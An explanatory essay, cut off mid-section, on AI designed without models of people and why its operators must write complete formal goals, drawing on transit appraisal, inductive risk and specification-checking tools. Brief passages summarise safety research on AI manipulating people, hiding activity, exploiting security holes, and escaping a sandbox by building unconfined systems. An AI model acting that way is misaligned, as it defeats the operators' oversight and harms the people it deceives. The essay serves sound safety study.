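# Writing Complete Goals for AI That Has No Model of People

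## What an AI without human models is, and why it needs written goals

An AI without human models represents a technical domain, such as engineering or mathematics, but does not represent people or what they want, approve of, believe or are likely to do. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the case for building such systems, and its main example is a city's transport. Suppose that engineers have built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work, and want it to design a new city's mass transit system. They are not sure that it is safe, so they run it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, first on data about an invented city and then on stranger invented data. It returns designs that look reasonable, along with metrics and arguments in their favor. The engineers must then decide whether to give it the real city's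 data and build what it proposes.

Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, answered that it depends on whether the system models people. They argued that a system that has learned what people approve of can more easily produce a design that only looks good. But the same example shows a drawback of leaving out human models. A human planner knows, without instructions, that trains should run when people go to work, that a wheelchair should fit through the doors, and that the cheapest route is unacceptable if it goes through a cemetery. An AI without human models doesn't know any of this, so its operators, the people who set it tasks and use the results, have to write everything they care about into the task.

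Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish people's actual preferences from procedures for evaluating them. Actual preferences are what people would want on reflection, and people may not have full access to them. The procedures are stand-ins for those preferences, such as approval or what looks good to someone with limited time and information. They count human models among these procedures. A typical human model would be an accurate machine-learning model that predicts whether people would say yes or no to any outcome, given its description. The term also covers models that learn from what people say they want or how they behave, and models that imitate other parts of human thinking. In 2019, most practical AI safety research used human models in this sense, including programs that train AI on human judgments of its work.

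Their reasons for leaving human models out mostly concern what happens when something goes wrong. Any first AGI may contain bugs, and they argue that the worst results of a bug depend on information about people. If engineers try to build a system for one bounded task and accidentally build one that pursues an objective without limit, an objective about puzzles is safer than one about human preferences with the sign flipped. A good psychological model also makes it easier for an AI to manipulate people, hide activity from them and find holes in their security. An AI that accurately encodes human values and acts to satisfy them gives hostile actors something to threaten. Two further worries are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-directed creatures might develop goal-directed parts of its own, though they think human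 models raise that last risk only a little. They did not present these reasons as decisive, and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah disputes many of them.

### The difficulties its proponents concede

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that few people had tried this because nobody knows quite how to put such a system to work, a difficulty they call usefulness. A system that learns from people also picks up information about which behavior is useful. Without that source, someone has to solve what they call the specification problem, which is to specify the desired behavior, and only the desired behavior, in a complex domain. Their position therefore requires useful tasks to be turned into "well-specified, human-independent tasks", either by people on their own or by systems that also do not model people. Even if a machine could prove any theorem or manufacture things atom by atom, it is still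 unclear how anyone would use it to reach a good future, because wide access to a powerful system that encodes nobody's values does not obviously produce a world in which people's values are realized.

Under the heading "Specification Competitiveness / Do What I Mean", they concede that it is hard to see how anyone could automate the step from a vague task to a correct specification without modeling people. An explicit statement of a task, such as an objective to optimize, is fragile because people usually leave out things they care about. This is one reason researchers have moved toward vaguer, higher-level instructions and left the machine to work out the details.

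That nearly rules out one of the two routes. A system with no model of people can find a contradiction in a specification, or a bizarre result that satisfies it, but a person has to recognize the result as bizarre, so people have to do most of the writing.

The transit example also shows that the boundary between a technical domain and people is blurred. A transit system exists for riders, and a table of how many travel between each pair of stations each hour is already a small model of what people are likely to do. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that this task seems difficult to specify without modeling humans at all. They add that even abstract puzzles carry some information about their designers, and that modeling people may be the best way to perform well on some tasks.

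A year later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turned the idea into a training proposal called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from these fields. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a neural network computes internally, to make sure that the model's computation concerns only these problems.

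Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, did not think the restriction was enough to make an AI safe. In the limit of training, the model that best solves STEM problems would probably still acquire goals that put it at odds with people, and a model confined to the sandbox could build others that are not confined. The hope was that the absence of human modeling would make such developments easier to prevent. Hubinger saw usefulness as one of the biggest obstacles, but noted that solving pure STEM problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and could help cure major illnesses. STEM AI cannot help align later systems with people, because its own safety depends on not modeling them.

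Hubinger calls the tasks "abstract" but says almost nothing else about how they would be set, leaving open who writes the problems and how a practical aim becomes one of them. This omission matters most where the promised benefits are largest. Whether a drug cures an illness with an acceptable burden on the patient is a question about patients, and somebody has to convert it into a question about molecules, such as how a chain of amino acids folds, before STEM AI can start.

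### What a written goal looks like

A formal specification is a statement of a task precise enough for a machine to check whether a result satisfies it. It can take several forms:

- An objective function gives every possible result a number, which the system tries to make as large or as small as it can: "minimize the average journey time over the trips in this table."
- A constraint is a condition that every acceptable result must meet: "construction costs at most 4 billion dollars."
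- A precondition and a postcondition state what must hold before a program runs and what must hold afterward: "if the input is a list of numbers, the output is the same numbers in ascending order."
- A theorem statement is a claim in a formal logic, for the system to prove: "for all propositions P and Q, if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true."

Even for a small task, a written goal has to settle details that the request leaves open. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A typical language model returns code for the first reading, whatever the user had in mind. Lahiri specifies the second reading with a postcondition that requires every number in the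 output to occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input to be in the output.

Without the second part, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. The full version also has gaps. It counts occurrences only in the input, so the output 1, 1, 3, 4 passes despite its duplicate, and 4, 3, 1 passes despite losing the order. Lahiri offers the postcondition as a way to tell two readings apart, and it does that well, but it doesn't fully specify what the user wanted, even for a one-line task.

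Lahiri uses two terms to describe this kind of shortfall precisely. A specification is sound if it never rejects a result the operator would accept, and complete if it rejects every result the operator would not accept. For a user who wants 1, 3, 4, the two-part postcondition is sound but incomplete.

Finding such a gap is part of validation, which checks that the specification matches what the operator meant. Verification checks that a result satisfies its specification. Systems engineers have long distinguished the two. NASA's systems engineering handbook defines verification as proof that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as a demonstration that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* cites the software engineer Barry Boehm, who in 1984 contrasted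 building the product right (verification) with building the right product (validation).

NASA's definitions concern the finished product. In a symposium presentation, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) applied the distinction to the requirements themselves. Requirements can meet every quality criterion and still be the wrong ones if they do not represent what the customer needs. Validating requirements means checking that they do, and this is the kind of validation that matters for a system without human models, because the written requirements are all the system gets.

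Machines can do much of the verification. Tests check a program on finitely many inputs, runtime checks cover every execution in use, and proofs cover all possible inputs. None of this helps with validation, which requires a comparison with the operator's intent. As Lahiri points out, the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. A language model can at least give its users a plausible guess at what they want, which they can then correct, but an AI without human models cannot.

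### The argument in four premises

Together, these difficulties form an argument against relying on written goals. Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of it, though they don't lay it out this way.

1. The system acts on the specification alone.
2. So every value judgment in the task, meaning every decision about what matters and how much that facts alone do not settle, must be in the specification, or the system settles it arbitrarily.
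3. Operators cannot write complete specifications for useful work.
4. Strong optimization sacrifices what the specification leaves out.

If all four hold, an AI without human models that is powerful enough to be worth building will tend to produce results on useful work that satisfy its written goal but damage something its operators care about.

An AI without human models acts on its specification alone, almost by definition, because a developer who gives it the operator's intent in some other way has built a human model. The one exception is that people choose the training problems. A system trained on thousands of bridges that people wanted may keep some habits that suit people, even though it doesn't represent anyone's wishes.

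"Arbitrarily" here means only that the operators' wishes played no part in the choice, which may still turn out fine. Suppose two transit plans satisfy every clause equally well, but one leaves a poor district without night service. The choice between them will depend on something like the order of the search, a rounding difference, or a habit from training. How often this happens depends on how many value judgments a technical task involves. A transit network involves many, while a claim about whole numbers may involve hardly any.

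The argument depends most on whether operators can write complete specifications for useful tasks, which is an empirical question. The concession in the 2019 essay is that people usually leave things out, but some tasks, such as sorting a list, are easy to specify completely. If enough valuable engineering resembles sorting in this respect, operators can live with the restriction.

Strong optimization makes omissions from a specification harmful. A weak system given an incomplete transit specification will return something close to existing networks, because those are the easiest designs to find, and they already meet many requirements that nobody wrote down. A stronger system searches much further from existing designs, where a network would meet those unwritten requirements only by luck. Someone could therefore accept every other step of the argument and still favor the approach if operators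 can get useful work out of weak or limited optimization.

### The nearest systems that exist

Nobody has built a general AI without human models. The general-purpose systems of 2026 are language models trained on vast amounts of human writing, and Kumar and Garrabrant judged in 2019 that training on human text and video was much more likely to produce human models than training in an artificially generated virtual world. Evidence on the four premises therefore has to come from systems that approximate an AI without human models. One of the closest is a theorem prover that receives only a formal statement.

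Most such provers work in Lean, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. A user states a theorem and builds a proof by applying tactics, small programs that each move the proof forward. Lean assembles a data structure that encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion, and a trusted component called the kernel checks that the structure is valid. Mathlib, a collaborative library, supplies definitions and proved theorems.

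*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 Lean statements from a team centered on Google DeepMind, contains many specifications of this kind. One entry is Robin Hartshorne's conjecture that there are no indecomposable vector bundles of rank 2 on projective space of dimension 7 or more. The entry states the conjecture in an English comment and then in Lean, with the placeholder "sorry" where a proof should go. A solver succeeds by replacing the placeholder with a proof that the kernel accepts without forbidden axioms. The English comment has no effect on the outcome. The maintainers call a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended mathematics a misformalization, and the kernel will accept a proof of one as readily as any other proof. Verification in Lean is about as good as verification gets, but it does not include validation, which is checking that the formal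 statement matches the intended mathematics.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, works from statements like these. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network with 3 billion parameters whose only input is the current state of a Lean proof, which consists of the hypotheses so far and the goals that remain. The network returns a list of tactics to try and an estimate of how hard the rest of the proof will be, and a tree search uses both to explore possible proofs. The network never receives the problem in English, so if the Lean statement differs from the question a mathematician had in mind, nothing in the input can reveal the difference. The premise that the system acts on the specification alone holds almost perfectly for this prover.

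Its designers still had to decide what counts as a good proof. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so training favors short proofs. When a proof splits into branches, its length is the length of its longest branch. Hubert and colleagues note that adding up all the branches would have been a natural alternative, but they chose the longest branch because it encourages the prover to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty. The score doesn't measure whether a person could follow the proof or learn anything from it.

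Judging by its input, AlphaProof is an AI without human models, but its training exposed it to some information about people, so what it has learned fits that description only approximately. The developers first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of public code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written for Mathlib. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the network practiced on about 80 million Lean problems and learned from its own successful proofs and disproofs. A version of Google's Gemini language model had produced those problems by translating about one million problems from ordinary language. The translations did not need to be faithful, because a mistranslated problem can still be proved or disproved, so this practice gave the network no reason to work out what a problem's author had meant. But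 the public text includes explanations and comments that people wrote for each other, and each of the million original problems exists because somebody thought it worth setting.

Before AlphaProof could prove answers to the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, human experts and a language model trained on human writing had to turn the questions into human-independent tasks, the step that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Several of these asked contestants to find something, such as all functions with a certain property, so they needed a proposed answer before they could be stated as theorems. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of candidate answers, AlphaProof quickly refuted the vast majority of the wrong ones, and the team set it to prove the rest. AlphaProof solved three of the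 five problems. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal.

Provers are a weaker guide to what strong optimization sacrifices, since a proof, unlike a railway, does not displace anyone. They are a good guide to how far a task can go on a written statement alone, which by 2026 was a long way. OpenAI announced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, which establishes two of the four alternatives in the official Navier–Stokes prize problem. The accompanying Lean proof used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, changing only imports, attributes, namespace and notation. OpenAI's models learn from human text and are further from the 2019 proposal than AlphaProof is, but they had to prove a statement that other people had already written and vetted.

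## Value judgments inside engineering and scientific specifications

Engineering and scientific specifications contain value judgments. Engineers and scientists often treat specifications as factual documents about loads, speeds and error rates, and assume that somebody else has already dealt with the values. The operators of an AI without human models therefore have more value judgments to write down than they would if this assumption were true, as a choice between two railway plans shows.

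### Two transit designs

Suppose a search for a city's new transit network has narrowed to two designs. Design A saves passengers 12 million hours a year, and planners expect 3 people a year to die on it. Design B saves 9 million hours, with 1 expected death. If an hour saved is worth v pounds and a prevented death is worth d pounds, A scores 12,000,000v − 3d and B scores 9,000,000v − d, so A scores higher when d is less than 1,500,000v. That threshold is 15 million pounds if an hour is worth 10 pounds, and 7.5 million if an hour is worth 5. If the planners leave deaths out of the score, d is zero and A scores higher at any positive value of time.

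The hours and deaths are forecasts, which engineers can get right or wrong, but v and d are value judgments that better engineering cannot determine. No setting of them is neutral. For example, a planner who dislikes putting a price on lives might count an hour of delay as equal to an hour of life. The threshold is then 1.5 million hours, or about 171 years. Nobody who dies in a crash loses that many years of life, so this rule always selects A.

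Transport authorities assign a monetary value to preventing a death. In 2002 a British minister told Parliament that the transport department valued each prevented death at 1.14 million pounds in 2000 prices, for both roads and railways, according to Hansard (2002), the official record. *A Scoping Study on the Valuation of Risks to Life and Health* gives a later figure of 1.6 million pounds in 2010 prices. At that value, B is the better choice only if an hour of a passenger's time is worth less than about 1.07 pounds, so on official British values the city should build A. Norway's figure, which the European Commission reproduces in its road safety material, was 26.5 million kroner in 2005 prices. That was a little over 2 million pounds at the time, and it leads to the same choice. An operator who values time at 10 pounds an hour and prefers B values a prevented death at more than 15 million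 pounds, several times what either government uses, even allowing for inflation.

The Department for Transport's *A valuation of road accidents and casualties in Great Britain* explains that the British figure for a casualty adds up human costs (pain, grief and suffering), lost output and medical costs. The figure rests on willingness to pay, the amount people would pay for a small cut in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay 16 pounds to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay 1.6 million pounds to prevent one expected death. These amounts can be measured, but somebody first had to decide that they are the right thing to measure, and whether a rich person's larger payment should count for more.

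Valuing an hour involves just as many decisions. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* notice on its appraisal data describes values that differ by mode of travel, purpose and distance, with further tables by income band. An objective that used the income figures directly would favor a line through a wealthy suburb over an equally busy line through a poor one. The department's *Appraisal, Modelling and Evaluation Strategy* (2026) describes research on weights with the opposite effect, which count a pound of benefit for more when it goes to a poorer household. The department also plans a new national study that will revisit small time savings. Design A's 12 million hours could consist of 720 million savings of one minute each, and saving sixty people a minute each may not be worth as much as saving one person an hour.

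A specification also needs rules for comparing costs and benefits that fall in different years. British appraisers raise the value of travel time by 1.5 percent a year in real terms, according to another Department for Transport *Forthcoming change* notice. At that rate, travel time worth 10 pounds today will be worth 15.63 pounds in 30 years, and unless the price of a death rises as fast, a close comparison will shift toward A. Appraisers also reduce future costs and benefits by a discount rate, the subject of HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026). At 3 percent a year, a death 30 years from now counts for 0.41 of a death today, and at 1 percent it counts for 0.74.

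### Constraints, tolerated failures and boundaries

Planners can try to avoid pricing deaths by making safety a constraint. Suppose the specification allows at most 2 expected deaths a year and the objective counts only hours. This rejects A, however many hours it saves. But it also treats a network with 2 expected deaths as no worse than a network with none, so an optimizer will not give up one saved minute to get from 2 deaths to 1. The constraint prices a death at zero up to the limit and at infinity beyond it, which is a stranger valuation than any in the official tables. Choosing a safety margin also involves a value judgment. A beam that can carry twice the heaviest expected load costs more than one that can carry one and a half times that load, and the choice between them weighs money against the harm from an unforeseen load.

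A tolerated probability of failure also implies a price for saving a life. British safety law requires railway companies to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, which in practice means weighing the cost of a measure against the harm it would prevent. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff explains that companies usually compare the cost per life saved with an official value. A device that costs £1 million and should save two statistical lives over its working life costs £500,000 per life saved.

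Suppose that better signals would cut the lifetime chance of a collision that kills 20 people from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100. They would prevent 0.2 expected deaths, so at 1.6 million pounds per death prevented, they are worth buying only if they cost less than 320,000 pounds. Choosing between a limit of 1 in 50 and a limit of 1 in 100 therefore means choosing how much to spend to save a life, although both limits look like technical requirements for signals. The calculation also treats 20 deaths in one crash as equal to 20 separate deaths, which is another value judgment. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013), a study of British practice, covers large-scale accidents among other subjects.

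ORR, Britain's rail regulator, found that the industry was inconsistent in how it tested the legal standard of reasonable practicability. A year later, ORR reported that the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, had launched a training course and updated its guidance and its cost-benefit tool. RSSB has also revised the value of preventing a fatality that its members use, according to its *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*. People can work with a phrase like "reasonably practicable" because they share a rough sense of what is reasonable, and training can bring their readings closer together. An AI without human models would need the value itself, and a specification containing last year's value would stay out of date until somebody rewrote it.

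Deciding which effects to count matters even more than weighting them, since any effect left out has a weight of zero. According to European Commission material, Norway's long list of valued impacts is not exhaustive and omits intrusion into habitats. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A4.1 Social Impact Appraisal* requires planners to assess eight social impacts in every appraisal. The department's 2026 strategy adds to what appraisals should cover, including a planned method for counting unemployed people who can reach jobs because of a new line, which the department describes as filling a gap. But the independent panel that reviewed the guidance generally advised against adding further detail, and the department will add impacts only where they could make a material difference. Analysts' time is limited, so deciding what to count includes deciding which effects are too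 small to measure.

A specification for a transit network also assumes that the city should have one. Moving homes closer to jobs, or running more buses on existing roads, might serve the same residents better, but the specification allows neither. The Department for Transport wants models that compare different types of transport early, so that planners do not commit to one too soon. An optimizer cannot make that comparison, because its specification contains no alternatives to the network.

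### How much evidence is enough

Scientific specifications usually require value judgments too. Whether a chemical causes cancer at a given dose doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but the evidence seldom settles the question completely, so somebody has to decide when it is strong enough.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that deciding how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis is an ethical decision. No scientific hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. People rightly demand more confidence about the drug. Rudner also wondered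 what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before the first atomic explosion, and whether they had consciously asked themselves the question in that form.

The philosopher Carl Hempel named the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk." Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the idea to earlier stages of research as well as the final decision about a hypothesis, using studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Toxicologists dose rats with dioxins for two years and test whether they develop significantly more cancer than undosed rats. A lenient test produces more false positives, which lead to overregulation and cost industry money, while a strict test produces more false negatives, which lead to underregulation and harm public health. Using more rats would reduce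 both kinds of error, but a study with only 200 rats cost roughly 3 million dollars.

Cancer studies in rats usually test each dose on 50 animals, so a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred would look harmless. If people responded as the rats did, the same dose would cause 10,000 extra cancers in a city of a million.

Reading the evidence required judgment too. Pathologists read the same rat-liver slides, from a Dow Chemical study published in 1978, three times and counted different numbers of tumors. The original team read them first, followed by a pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and seven pathologists in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The seven disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 reading. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have removed the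 problem, because they could recognize signs of poisoning in livers from the two higher dose groups.

Scientists had to choose between a model in which dioxin is harmless below some threshold dose and one in which every dose carries some risk. Both were plausible readings of the data. Countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

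In Douglas's account, values help decide which error to risk when the evidence leaves room for doubt, but they are not themselves evidence. "Find the safe dose of dioxin" is therefore an incomplete specification for an AI without human models. Its operators would have to add a significance level, a rule for borderline slides and a way of treating low doses, and these choices could change the answer a hundredfold.

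Critics have challenged the argument, including Brian MacGillivray, who rejected it for risk assessment in 2019. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, replied that MacGillivray's criticisms work against some versions of it, but that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs no formal method can resolve. These trade-offs matter for written specifications because a system without human models cannot resolve them on its own.

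### Leaving the decision to others

The best-known reply to Rudner is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment. He concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, but should report probabilities and let people who face particular decisions apply their own values.

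Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician deciding whether to inoculate a child and a veterinarian deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey need different levels of confidence, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will give one of them the wrong answer. Suppose tests show a 0.999 probability that the batch is clean. If harming a monkey is 99 times as bad as protecting it is good, the veterinarian should inoculate at any probability above 0.99, so 0.999 is enough. If harming a child is 9,999 times as bad as protecting it is good, the physician needs a probability above 0.9999 and should not inoculate. Both can decide correctly if the scientist reports the probability.

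Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports that the probability is 0.999 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.999, and accepting that hypothesis also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that the view needs a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to put into practice, and does not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confidence. More recently, Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revived Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that they must make value judgments for practical reasons related to how they communicate their results.

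Jeffrey's proposal suits an AI without human models. Operators could ask it for the probable hours saved and deaths caused by designs A and B, then choose between them without writing down how they weigh deaths against hours. The premise that the specification must contain every value judgment therefore needs an exception for those the operators make themselves.

The scope of the exception depends on the task. The operators still decide which outcomes the system should estimate, and if they ask only about hours and deaths, they will learn nothing about habitats. Some judgments also affect the probabilities. A system estimating dioxin's risk can average over the threshold model and its rival instead of picking one, but it then needs a starting weight for each. Jeffrey noted a similar difficulty in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory, which makes degrees of confirmation a matter of logic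 but leaves the choice of confirmation function as a practical decision.

The larger limit is that reporting probabilities helps people compare designs but does not determine which designs a system should look for. If a city can build or omit each of 30 stations, there are more than a billion possible networks, and nobody can read a billion sets of probabilities. The system can discard any network that is worse than another on every criterion the operators care about. But that rule cannot choose between A and B, because A saves more hours and B saves more lives, and it eliminates fewer networks with each criterion the operators add. To get a short list, somebody has to write down at least a rough exchange rate between the criteria. So a system that outputs only probabilities would make specification much easier for assessment, such as testing a vaccine or checking a bridge, but would help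 much less with design.

### Tasks that look free of values

Some tasks seem to need no exchange rates. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives theorem proving as an example of a human-independent task. Douglas's argument helps test such claims because it exempts scientists from weighing the consequences of error in two cases, when there is almost no chance of being wrong and when a mistake would affect nothing outside their field. Douglas's example of the second case is work on the coherence of atom beams.

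Theorem proving meets the condition of near certainty. Once a proof assistant has checked a proof, so little doubt remains that nobody needs to ask how bad an error would be. People's values influenced which theorem they wanted to prove, but the system does not have to settle that question. Defenders of value-free science similarly argued that choosing research problems comes before science and is not part of it. Rudner agreed that problem choice was too weak a basis for claiming that scientists make value judgments in their work, so he based his argument on the acceptance of hypotheses.

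Using a theorem to represent a practical goal involves a value judgment. Engineers might ask a prover to show that a signaling system never lets two trains occupy the same section of track. The proof involves no such judgment, but treating the theorem as the meaning of "safe" does, because it does not cover derailments or a passenger caught in a door. Somebody made that judgment when choosing the theorem, and nothing in the statement the prover receives shows that there was a choice.

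Protein structure prediction, which works out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is an intermediate case. The correct shape does not depend on anyone's wishes, but predictions can be wrong, and whether an error matters depends on who uses the prediction. A biologist studying how proteins evolved may lose little. A company that drops a promising drug because it seems not to fit the predicted protein may deprive patients of a treatment, while one that pursues a drug because of a falsely predicted fit wastes months in the laboratory.

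Choosing the scoring rule also requires a judgment. One badly misplaced loop greatly worsens a score that averages squared errors, but has little effect on a score that counts the atoms within a set distance of their true positions. That loop may form the pocket where a drug binds, and a drug designer may care little about the rest of the protein. The same prediction task is therefore close to value-free for the biologist but involves trade-offs for the drug company. Whether a specification needs value judgments depends on how people will use the result as well as on the subject.

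### Judgments that people can dispute

Having to write these judgments down also makes them easier to notice. A planner who picks design A by instinct may never notice the price that the choice puts on a death, but an objective with d set at 1.6 million pounds shows it. Rudner thought that scientific objectivity depends partly on being precise about the value judgments in an inquiry, and that scientists who make them unconsciously leave part of their method out of control. A language model that has learned from human writing also weighs hours against lives when asked to plan a railway, but the price it uses is not written down, so an operator can only estimate it by posing many choices and comparing the answers.

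British transport planning shows how public argument over written values can work. The Department for Transport's *TAG data book* publishes every value that its guidance refers to, so critics can dispute specific ones. Transport for the North, a regional body that considers the present method unfair to northern England, recommends five technical changes in its *Phase 2 Northern Appraisal Playbook* (2026). One is to use regional evidence on the jobs that a scheme creates in places that need them, instead of assuming that the jobs move there from elsewhere in the country. The Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review*, by a panel of academics, examined whether the whole framework deserves confidence. Francis (2018) clarified what one of the figures means in a letter to a transport journal, *£2m fatal accident value is not the cost to society*, which points out that the official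 value of preventing a fatal accident does not represent money that anybody spent.

However, few people take part, and the values change slowly. *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, by the British transport research company TRL, notes that the method for valuing lost output has not changed since 1993, nor the willingness-to-pay method since 1997. The Department for Transport now plans to re-estimate the values of life and health because a scoping study found that they need updating. The panel of academics judged that the guidance is not always accessible to non-technical readers, and the department is developing an AI chatbot to help people navigate it.

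The experts who set the values also disagree. *A Scoping Study on the Valuation of Risks to Life and Health* lists a year of life at 60,000 pounds in general government guidance and at 27,000 pounds, in 2004 prices, at the environment department. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* (2026) proposes a framework for making decisions consistent across departments while each keeps its own way of estimating. Until officials adopt something like it, the value of a year of life in a specification could depend on which department wrote it. A computed result can hide such disagreements by appearing neutral. The philosopher Robert Audi observes that if proper scientific method requires moral judgments, it is harder to appeal to that method as a neutral way to settle moral disputes.

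British ministers can also overrule the economists who set prices such as the value of a prevented death. The minister who gave Parliament that value in 2002 added that decisions on transport investments did not rest on cost-benefit ratios alone. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* likewise says that a public project whose measured benefits are smaller than its costs is not automatically poor value for money. An optimizer working from the same prices discards most alternatives before any minister sees them, so whoever writes a price into its objective has more power than the economists who publish that price today.

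## What a complete specification would have to contain

People can dispute the weight an objective gives a consideration only if its writers included that consideration. The premise that operators cannot write complete specifications for useful work is about the considerations they leave out. Its strength depends on what "complete" means, because programmers already write complete specifications for some tasks, but doing so may be impossible for others.

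### Measuring soundness and completeness

A specification is sound if it passes everything the operator would accept, and complete if it passes nothing the operator would reject. Either property is easy to get without the other. A specification with no conditions is sound because it passes everything, and one with contradictory conditions is complete because it passes nothing.

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, expect that a specification will usually allow more programs than the user would accept, because people describe what they want imperfectly. A request to "create a file at /some/path" leaves out the file's contents, its owner and who may read it.

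In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) proposed estimating a specification's soundness and completeness from a few tests, each consisting of an input and a correct output. A specification counts as sound on these tests if it accepts every correct output. To estimate completeness, a script alters the correct outputs, for instance by dropping a number from a list, and a program verifier checks each altered output against the specification. The completeness score is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects, so a specification that rejects 9 out of 10 scores 0.9.

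Lahiri tried this on specifications in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves that code meets its stated conditions. One task was to find the elements that two lists share. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, had written two postconditions:

- Every number in the result appears in both lists.
- No number appears in the result twice.

The researchers who assembled the tasks had reviewed this specification and given it their highest rating, strong. One test used the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, which share 4 and 5. The specification accepts the result 4, 5 and rejects the altered result 6, which is not in the second list. But it also accepts 4 alone and 5 alone, and it scored only 0.6. As Lahiri pointed out in *Intent Formalization*, even an empty list passes, because it contains no number that could break either condition. A program that always returns an empty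 list would therefore satisfy this specification for every pair of lists.

The first postcondition uses a one-way implication, so it requires only that every number in the result be in both lists. Replacing that one symbol with a two-way implication, under which a number is in the result if and only if it is in both lists, adds the missing requirement that every shared number appear. The lone 4, the lone 5 and the empty list then fail.

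Even the corrected version contains a decision that the request left open. If the lists are 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, the answer could be one 2 or two. Someone comparing guest lists wants each shared name once, while someone comparing shopping baskets may want to count both cartons of milk. In that case the corrected specification is unsound, because it rejects the right answer. The verifier cannot detect this, because altered outputs reveal gaps only relative to the correct outputs, and only the user can say what those are.

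People also make mistakes when they write down correct outputs. Lahiri's tool rejected a few specifications that reviewers had called strong, but the errors were in tests that the researchers had miscopied. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. The tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications, and its scores mostly matched the human labels, but it also found at least two specifications that reviewers had overrated. One was for a task that asked for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so an answer of a million would pass for the list 1, 2, 3.

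An incomplete specification can still get a perfect score. Lahiri's tool alters a list by dropping or inserting a number but never by changing the order, so a specification loses no points for ignoring order. Lahiri later noted that the alterations should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems make.

Preconditions need a check too. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes a version of the method in which the verifier tests whether the postcondition holds whenever the precondition does. If no input can meet the precondition, this test succeeds for every correct output, and the specification looks sound. But it also succeeds for every altered output, so the completeness score is zero, which exposes the mistake.

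### Three senses of "complete"

These scores measure input-output completeness, the narrowest of three senses of completeness. A specification is input-output complete if it determines which outputs are acceptable for every input to a function. The standard example is sorting, where the one-line specification "the same numbers in ascending order" allows exactly one output for each of infinitely many lists.

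Larger specifications can be input-output complete too. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system that used AI to translate the prose standards for 20 network message formats, including the one computers use to look up web addresses (DNS), into a specialized formal language. The resulting specifications are detailed enough for a compiler to turn them into programs that read the messages, with a proof that each program is correct.

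A specification is model-complete if it ranks every outcome that a particular model of the environment can represent. The transit objective that adds up hours saved and subtracts a penalty for each death is model-complete if the model describes networks only by hours and deaths. The planner can then score any two designs and compare them.

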